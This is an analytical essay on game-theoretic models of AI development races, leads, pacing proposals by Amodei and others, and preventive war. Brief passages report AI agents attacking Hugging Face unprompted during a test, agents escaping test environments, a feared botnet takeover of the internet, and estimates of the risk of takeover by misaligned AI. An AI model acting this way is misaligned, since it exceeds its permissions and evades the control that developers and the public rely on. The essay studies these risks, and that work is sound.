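The number m measures the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result for two fully informed competitors approaches the earlier one, in which the leader's safety is D/e. The follower's safety is (1 − e) × D/e, so in the earlier example, with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the follower would be half as careful as the leader.

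Luck generally makes the race safer. Cutting precautions isn't worth the danger if it only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, and as m approaches zero, both states take full precautions. Disaster is no longer certain when the two states are equally capable.

Luck also changes the effect of information. When states learn about each other, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions sharply. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information if m is above about 6 and safer if m is below that. A state that doesn't know even its own capability is still at least as safe as one that knows only its own.

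Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate the case for openness. The United States had built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, and they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly showing how few missiles it had. Their example for secrecy is South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and hid its programme so well that no rival raced to match it.

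These examples fit the model only loosely. Building missiles quickly is different from building unsafe ones, and the examples don't show that American engineers cut precautions because they thought they were behind. Wartime fear of Germany fits better, since the Manhattan Project's leaders couldn't see Germany's progress and assumed it was as capable as they were.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the race became more dangerous. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it spends less on safety. The loser, which is usually weaker and less careful, adds its own risk. This version is probably closer to AI development, in which several companies train and test similar systems at the same time.

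### The capable follower with a lot to lose

In the models discussed so far, each competitor makes a single choice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn over time, so a state can also wait until it understands the technology better.

In the model, each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and may move up each round. A state can deploy nothing, the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is therefore less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

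Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. The follower can wait and hope to catch up, or it can deploy the only version it has. A simplified version of this choice shows why some followers gamble. Count winning as 0, losing as −e and a disaster as −1. Let p be the chance that deploying the technology ends the race, either through victory or through a disaster, and let r be the chance of a disaster. A follower that expects to lose anyway gets −e if it waits. If it deploys the technology it gets

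−r − (1 − p) × e,

so it gains by gambling if

e × p > r.

In one of the paper's examples, r is 0.11 for a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build. The other numbers below are illustrative.

| Follower | Enmity (e) | Chance of ending the race (p) | e × p | Choice when r = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, moderate enmity | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Waits |
| Capable, high enmity | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Gambles |
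| Weak, high enmity | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Waits |

A follower is dangerous when it badly wants to avoid losing and has a reasonable chance of winning if it takes the risk of deploying early. A follower with less at stake can accept defeat, and a much weaker one gains too little from trying. The leader may respond to a dangerous follower by also deploying early, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

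If the dangerous follower catches up, it becomes more careful, because at level 2 it can deploy a version that is as powerful as its old one but much better understood. In the paper's example, the chance of a disaster per attempt falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. A close race can then be safer than one with a clear leader, which is the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

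At moderate enmity, the follower waits while it is behind but takes some risk once it catches up, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous. At very low enmity, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, so the gap doesn't affect the risk.

In principle, a third country could make a dangerous race safer either by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against recommending this in general, because the third country could easily misjudge how capable or desperate the follower is, and helping a weak follower could make it dangerous. They consider reducing enmity more promising, which never increases the risk in their model.

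### How safer technology can invite more risk

States in this model sometimes hold back their most powerful technology because it is too dangerous. If researchers make it somewhat safer, states may start using it, and the total risk can rise.

In an example with enmity of 0.3, the states' choices depend on r, the chance of a disaster when a state deploys the most powerful version it can build. If r is above about 20 per cent, a leader and a follower at different levels both wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if they reach the same level. If r is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

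If safety research reduces r from 25 to 15 per cent, then under the model and the paper's numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 16 per cent. Further reductions in r would lower this risk, because the states would already be using their most powerful technology and could not become more reckless. But even if r fell to 5 per cent, the overall risk would still be slightly higher than before the research began.

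Autonomous weapons could work this way. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of accidentally killing civilians or escalating a crisis. A partial safety improvement might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to field while much of the danger remains. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists might sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

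The argument that safety research can backfire doesn't apply when competitors are already deploying their most powerful systems, because the research then simply reduces risk. Competitors are more likely to be doing this when enmity between them is high. To know whether a particular advance in AI safety would backfire, we would need to know which systems companies or states are holding back and how much safer those systems would have to be for them to release them.

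The calculation also describes the safest equilibrium. Some versions of the race have several, and competitors who distrust each other may end up in a more dangerous one.

### The value of being first

Two other models start with no competitor ahead, so they can't show what a lead changes, but they help explain why competitors feel pressure to hurry.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. If the benefit of being first is greater than the perceived risk of hurrying, both are likely to hurry. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The countries can get stuck because each would lose by slowing down alone, even though both would gain by slowing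 down together.

In that model, countries' beliefs about first-mover advantage matter as much as whether the advantage is real. The United States and China could race each other for an advantage that doesn't exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity (e) in the other models can be high either because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Convincing governments that a lead in AI brings a decisive strategic advantage would therefore raise e, even if they were no more hostile to each other than before.

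Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why three AI companies hurry. Each wants a commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

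Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the two probabilities. That share depends on the order, because removing one cause changes how much the other contributes. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. This average falls to 44 per cent when companies racing at full speed face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

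The calculation is weak evidence that the contest is this strong, because Gan assumed how fast the companies race and then set the strength of the contest to produce that speed. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an AI Futures Project scenario, so they aren't measurements either. The more useful result is that when one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a limit on all of them.

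### Which results hold when the assumptions change

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about luck and learning.

| Model | Cost of going faster | Can a weaker competitor get lucky? | Can waiting make the technology safer? | What happens if the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues | The company's own money | Yes | No | Both spend more |
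| Armstrong and colleagues | Risk to everyone | No | No | Risk rises |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Risk to everyone | Yes | No | Risk rises if capabilities are public |
| Stafford and colleagues | Risk to everyone | Yes | Yes | Risk falls if the follower is capable and enmity is high, and otherwise usually rises |

The effect of enmity is the most robust result. In all three models with a shared risk, enmity increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model assumes that enmity is the reason to cut precautions. But letting competitors choose repeatedly or adding luck did not reverse the effect.

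The claim that a longer lead makes a race safer is less robust. It holds when the leader sets its precautions according to how close its rival is. It can fail when the follower might win with technology it doesn't understand and would be more careful if it understood the technology better. A very long lead is safe in nearly all the models, since a follower with no real chance gives up. The models' results differ most for a medium-sized lead over a capable and desperate rival.

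More competitors usually mean more danger. In Gan's model, each company races harder as the number of companies grows, provided that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. One exception arises when competitors know only their own capability, as in the five-team example. The other arises in a three-state version of the model by Stafford and colleagues, where two leaders and one follower can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie.

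Public knowledge of capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how decisive the race is assumed to be. It may also matter for reasons that one-round models leave out. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, as summarized by Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace.

The idea that safety research can backfire has the narrowest support. It comes from the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which the research makes the most powerful version less dangerous. If the research instead made precautions less time-consuming, it would act like a higher μ in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a higher μ always reduces the risk. A safety technique may therefore discourage recklessness if it saves time, but encourage it if it makes a powerful system seem acceptable.

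### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

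Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of a setback at the end, which only players who won or tied could suffer. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered their main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported none of them. They expected players to choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. They also could not predict unsafe choices from a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks.

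In a search for other patterns across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just done so. This result was statistically significant in every reported version of the analysis.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is much less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was just significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), but not without that control (p = 0.113). It also depended on the player's previous choice, and the estimates suggest that for players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play.

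The researchers did this analysis after their original hypotheses had failed, so it is better treated as an idea for a new experiment than as a confirmed result. Players also got ahead or fell behind through their own earlier choices rather than by assignment, so it is hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits of the people who fell behind.

A model of players who follow a few simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move, also reproduces the broad pattern of choices across the three groups. This adds little independent support, because the researchers chose the rules after seeing the data and adjusted the model's settings to fit.

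The experiment also differs from the main models in that a player's unsafe choices could set back only that player, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone. Stafford and colleagues found that their two main results also hold when the risk is private, so the difference may not matter much for a calculating competitor. But people who take chances with their own winnings might be more careful if a mistake would also hurt their opponent, or less careful if someone else would bear part of the loss. The experiment can't show which, and its players were individuals playing for small sums with no enmity between them, not governments or companies.

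## Using a lead to buy time for safety

A leader that is seven months ahead could stop for seven months, use the time to make its technology safer, and still be level with its nearest rival when it resumed. People who worry about AI therefore often want a careful company or country to be in the lead. The plan works only if the leader knows it is ahead, is willing to slow down, uses the time in a way that reduces the risk, and finishes the work before its rival overtakes it.

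Past leaders have failed on the first two points. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept working at full speed after learning that Germany was far behind, and American officials did not know how much time they had to check their calculations before the Castle Bravo test.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose a follower is L months behind, counted in months of the leader's full-speed progress. The leader slows to a fraction s of full speed while the follower moves at f, which is greater than s. The gap shrinks by f − s each month, so the follower draws level after

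L / (f − s) months.

In each of those months the leader gives up 1 − s months of progress, so it delays the frontier by

(1 − s) × L / (f − s) months.

If a leader with a seven-month lead slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up after 14 months. In that time the leader makes the progress it would have made in seven months at full speed, so the frontier is delayed by seven months, the length of the lead.

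As long as the follower keeps going at full speed, the leader's speed doesn't affect this result. The leader could stop completely for seven months or run at 90 per cent of full speed for 70 months, and the delay would be seven months either way.

The leader gains more if the follower slows down too, for instance because it has fewer new models to copy. If f falls to 0.75, the follower needs 28 months to catch up and the delay is 14 months, twice the lead.

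Let k be the progress the follower loses for each month the leader gives up. In the last example, the leader gives up half a month of progress every month and the follower loses a quarter of a month, so k is 0.5. The delay is then L / (1 − k), again whatever speed the leader chooses.

| Lead | Delay if k = 0 | Delay if k = 0.25 | Delay if k = 0.5 | Delay if k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
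| 7 months | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Nobody has measured k. It is 0.5 in Gan's hypothetical example, where a six-month lead allows a 12-month stop.

Each of these delays uses up the whole lead. A leader that wants to finish three months ahead can use only four months of its seven-month lead, which at k = 0.5 allows a delay of eight months instead of 14. The calculation for a country also assumes that all its companies slow down together. If one slows down alone, its nearest domestic rival soon passes it, and the frontier then moves at full speed again.

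### When companies would choose to slow down

A company that has time to slow down may not want to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Safety research raises the safety threshold at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1.

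Let D be the frontier's distance above the threshold. There is danger only when D is positive. Disaster then strikes at a rate, called the hazard, that stays the same or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because the existing models stay unsafe until safety research catches up. That takes

D / g.

If the frontier is three months of full-speed progress above the threshold and safety research moves at half speed, the pause has to last six months. A leader seven months ahead could pause that long even if the follower never slowed down. If the frontier is a year above the threshold, the pause has to last two years, and a seven-month lead is far too short.

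Each company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one keeps pace with safety research while the other races, it gives up (1 − g)α. These two amounts determine what happens:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
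- If the hazard is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The hazard here is a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. The boundaries below use the paper's example values of α = 2 and β = 1.

| Speed of safety research (g) | Pacing becomes possible at a hazard of | Constant racing ends above a hazard of |
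|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth by staying at the threshold. But the companies tolerate a lot of danger. At g = 0.5, they would race at any hazard below 0.5. If time is in years, a constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year. The companies tolerate this much danger because racing makes their profits grow very fast and a disaster costs them only those profits. They would pace at lower hazards if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values to illustrate the model, so they are not estimates for real companies.

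### When the leader stops

In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races. A leader at the threshold can move at speed g and let the follower catch up, after which both keep pace with safety research. A leader above the threshold may pause immediately, or race a little further and then pause until either safety research or the follower catches up.

If safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because pausing would give up too much growth while the danger continued. A profit-seeking leader may therefore slow down when safety research is nearly keeping up, but race when that research is furthest behind.

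The leader's decision also depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, the leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, the follower has 0.1, and g is 0.5. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower catches up after 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 units of time. If both then keep to that speed, they remain safe permanently.

But suppose the follower will race whatever happens. Slowing down until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but a leader that maximises profit will still not slow down.

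### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also study a version of the model in which a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay, as when a company uses a new system in-house before releasing it. A company that secretly stops pacing gains 1 − g months of lead for every month of delay. If g is 0.5 and the delay is four months, the company will be two months ahead before its rival can respond.

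The length of the delay matters only at intermediate hazards, where companies can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. At lower hazards they will not pace no matter how short the delay is, and at higher hazards they can pace no matter how long it is. If time is again measured in years, the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other values are those of the last example, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about one month at a hazard of 0.6, three months at 0.75 and seven months at 0.9. Only the pattern matters, because the example discounts future profits far more steeply than real companies do.

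Letting outside evaluators see unreleased models would in effect shorten the delay. But followers learn from released models, so a leader that wants to keep its lead over China has a reason to wait longer before releasing its models.

The model leaves out one possible benefit of slowing down, which is that a company could move people and compute from making AI systems stronger to making them safer. In the model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do.

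### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, the first being that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Epoch AI's index does not show this acceleration, but it covers only models that outsiders can test.

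Amodei's second reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive or act on their own, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn what goes wrong by studying today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

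An Anthropic co-founder wants companies to use the time to run their operations better, align models with human values, study what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei expects coordinated pacing to provide time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by restricting chip sales and unauthorised distillation. But he accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*.

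These aims are hard to combine without an agreement with China. For a seven-month lead to allow a year's delay, k has to be about 0.42, and for two years it has to be about 0.71, with either delay using up the entire lead. For the United States to finish three months ahead, k would have to be 0.67 for a one-year delay and 0.83 for two years. Amodei proposes coordination with China, but as the last and perhaps hardest of his three steps, after placing outside evaluators inside each company and coordinating among democracies.

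In November, Amodei followed this with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small". One proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, so that researchers have time to examine it first.

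### How much time safety needs

The AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, in which Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

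Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This plan uses the lead to allow time for negotiations and doesn't assume that the lead is long enough to solve the safety problem.

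The AI Futures Project also used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much delay Amodei's waiting period would cause. If the period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If China did not slow down, the longer delay would use up half to 70 per cent of a seven-month lead. Lifland warns that the estimated delays are medians with high uncertainty.

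Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has roughly estimated how risk depends on the lead. He puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, at about 40 per cent. If Anthropic led by three months, he thinks the chance would still be high, perhaps around 20 per cent. He thinks a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would lower the risk substantially, but he gives no figure and considers such a lead unlikely.

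Greenblatt's figures are one person's judgement, not results from a model or an experiment. The fall from 40 to 20 per cent reflects more than the value of three months, because the lower figure also assumes that the leading company is somewhat willing to be careful.

He adds that the best time to slow down may be when AI has automated AI research, but that progress could then be so fast that even a drastic slowdown would gain little time. If research has become ten times as fast, cutting its speed to a tenth only restores the old pace. A leader that slows down earlier avoids this problem but may have less capable models to study.

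Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei asserts that good choices can make AI safe but doesn't really argue for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careful operation solves most problems with today's models, apart from their economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Yet he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

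In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, Amodei and Lifland disagree about D / g, the time safety research needs to catch up. Nobody has a way to measure D or g. Amodei's experience with current models is good evidence about those models but weaker evidence about AI far more capable than people, which is what Lifland and Greenblatt mainly fear. Their longer estimates also rest on judgement, since no such AI exists.

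### Whether compute makes pacing affordable

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US having about nine times as much AI compute as China matters more than its lead of a few months. His figure is slightly below the other estimates, so he is not relying on an especially favourable one.

A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the American company does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match its counterpart's speed by using the same amount of compute, about 29 per cent of its total, and give the rest to safety, security and customers.

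On these figures, a Chinese company working without American help would move at 1/1.9, or 53 per cent, of the American company's full speed. The American company could slow to the same speed without its lead shrinking. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, its lead would grow.

However, Chinese companies' measured lag has fluctuated around seven months since 2023. If they were moving at half the American speed, it would have grown by almost half a month every month. They seem to be keeping up by learning from American models, so Parrack's figures describe what would happen if that help ended or shrank as American companies slowed down.

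Parrack also argues that pacing might lose less time than it seems. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these. The United States could also use the time to secure its companies against espionage. If China can steal a finished model, he argues, the American lead is "functionally illusory".

Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run far more copies. If China used half its compute for research and an American programme matched that amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 17, times as much left for deployment. If three American companies each matched it separately, the United States would have 15 times as much. This would help an American economy or army that needed many AI workers, but it would help less if a single advance decided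 the contest.

China could reduce the American advantage by pooling its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs in separate projects. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. Parrack considers both objections. The second is serious because a slower pace gives Chinese chipmakers more time.

### Two kinds of slowdown

In one of two scenarios that ChinaTalk compares, the US government slows AI by limiting the compute that companies use for research, or their use of AI to automate that research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last.

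The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months of lead. If American companies halved the compute they use for research and nothing else changed, their lead over China would eventually fall from about 6.5 months to 3.25. If they cut it by three-quarters, the lead would disappear. Halving research compute is a large cut for a moderate loss of lead, but little of the lead would remain if the estimate were a few months too high.

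In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose that learning from American advances is worth about six months to Chinese companies. If American companies hold every model back for another six months, the models Chinese companies can learn from will be about six months older. The true gap might stay the same or widen.

ChinaTalk does not count holding back releases as pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. A delay protects the public from unsafe releases, but not from models in training or in use inside a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test. Domestic rivals would also find it harder to tell whether others were keeping to an agreed pace.

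Chinese companies' dependence on American models shortens L in the delay formula, because they catch up faster, but raises k, because they slow down when the Americans do. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from the United States. With no dependence, k would be zero and that lead would allow a delay of the same length. Today's lead of about seven months would allow a delay of about 14 months if k were 0.5.

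Stopping distillation might therefore add little to the time the United States could gain by slowing down, unless k is well below 0.5. A longer lead would also take time to develop, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned. Stopping distillation would still make the lead less dependent on guesses about how Chinese companies will respond.

### The view that any slowdown helps China

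President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and some commentators agree with him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win in AI. One is to produce the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and the other is to reach superintelligence first. He thinks the plan threatens both.

Open-weight models fit poorly with Amodei's plan, as Leavy describes it, because developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. China already leads this part of the market, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. This is a good objection to strict release rules, but it concerns how many people use a country's models rather than how capable its best model is. The United States could slow its strongest models and still release weaker ones openly.

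The argument about superintelligence depends on two further assumptions. One is that if the United States slowed down, China would not slow down enough to stay behind. The other is that the first country to reach superintelligence could control it. If it could not, arriving first would not be a victory, and Leavy's case would depend on the risk being small.

China's reaction also makes it hard to argue that the plan would simply help China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The newspaper had its own reasons to criticise the plan, which includes tighter export controls. But the two countries cannot both fall behind each other, so at least one set of critics must be wrong about who would gain.

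### Whether leaders slow down in practice

Anthropic offers the best available test, because it is among the leaders and says it has slowed down. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. It is also trying a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable.

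*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why six weeks is "very substantial". Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks, it would have lost about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

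But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, around 1 per cent of the lead over China, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over research, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do most white-collar work by about four weeks. The transfers of staff may matter more than either delay, since they slow one kind of work and speed up the other.

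Anthropic has also held back finished models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei said in October that keeping Mythos from general release until June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic gave up commercial advantage, but its staff could use the model in the meantime, so this was closer to ChinaTalk's second scenario than to a slowdown in development.

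Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It kept releasing products throughout the autumn. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. For that reason Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes the company did delay something.

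The leader's motives are also mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Limiting every company's pace could help Anthropic stay ahead. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. His objection is a stronger argument against letting Anthropic write the rules than against slowing down, because only a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead for safety.

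OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay that leaders slow down by choice. OpenAI stopped some work and cancelled a release because its agents had escaped from test environments, while Anthropic says that no incident prompted its delay.

Leaders in AI have used some of their lead to work on safety, which the United States hardly did with the atomic bomb, but so far they have used little of it to slow development. Anthropic says it will postpone training again in January if its security and alignment work is not ready. Another delay would be stronger evidence of its commitment to safety if an American rival had caught up by then.

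## What rivals do when they fall behind

A follower that expects the leader to gain a large advantage has five main options: speed up, steal, bargain, accept the gap or attack. It can combine them, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima when it started a crash programme, relied on its spies and negotiated over international control.

After its first nuclear test in 1964, China built a small arsenal and for decades did not try to match the American one, because a few bombs that survive an attack are enough to deter one. China could tolerate the gap as long as the larger American arsenal did not threaten those few bombs. A follower in AI might likewise accept having weaker models if it expected to lose only customers. It would find the gap much harder to accept if it thought the leader's AI could disarm it.

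A rival that falls behind can steal the leader's technology instead of attacking. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American project to build superintelligence would face a dilemma. If spies can copy its work, rivals will keep pace, but if they can't, rivals will have more reason to use force. Moving the project to a few heavily guarded sites would make it harder to steal from but easier to bomb.

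### Why promises do not help

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states fight when war leaves less to share. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of it, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better by splitting the 100 equally.

Rivals may fail to reach a deal and fight instead because they disagree about who would win. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. An AI leader that keeps its best models secret creates a similar problem, since its rivals have to guess how strong it is.

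War is also possible when both sides agree about the odds, because of what Fearon calls a commitment problem. A leader that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, and both sides would prefer that to war. But once the leader is strong, it will gain by breaking the promise, and no higher authority can stop it. The follower knows this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

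### When an attack pays

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for preventive attack. Let d be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the coming rise in the leader's chance of winning one. If both sides care enough about the long run, the follower gains by attacking when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

Suppose the follower's chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 20 per cent, so Δ is 0.3, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize. If the follower attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the prize. If it waits, the leader can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war and will accept no less in a deal, which leaves the follower 0.36. The follower therefore attacks. If a war would destroy 25 per cent of the prize instead, attacking now is worth 0.375 and waiting is worth 0.40, so the follower waits.

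The condition depends on how far the follower's chance is about to fall, not on its current level. A follower whose chance is about to fall from 35 to 5 per cent has the same reason to attack as one whose chance is about to fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

The speed of the change matters because Δ is the shift between one opportunity to bargain and the next. If the leader gained the same 30 points in ten steps of three points each, the condition would not be met at any step, and the leader could keep the peace with a series of concessions. A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore more dangerous than a gradual gain of the same size.

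Since Δ cannot exceed 1, the condition never holds if a war would destroy at least half of the prize. An all-out nuclear war would surely destroy that much, so in this model a follower would attack a nuclear-armed leader only if it expected the fighting to stay limited.

### Plans against China's bomb

A leader can also fear losing its advantage when a follower is about to catch up. In 1963 the United States was far ahead of China in nuclear weapons, but President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that he wondered aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy China's nuclear plants. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to show that his government did much more than talk about stopping China.

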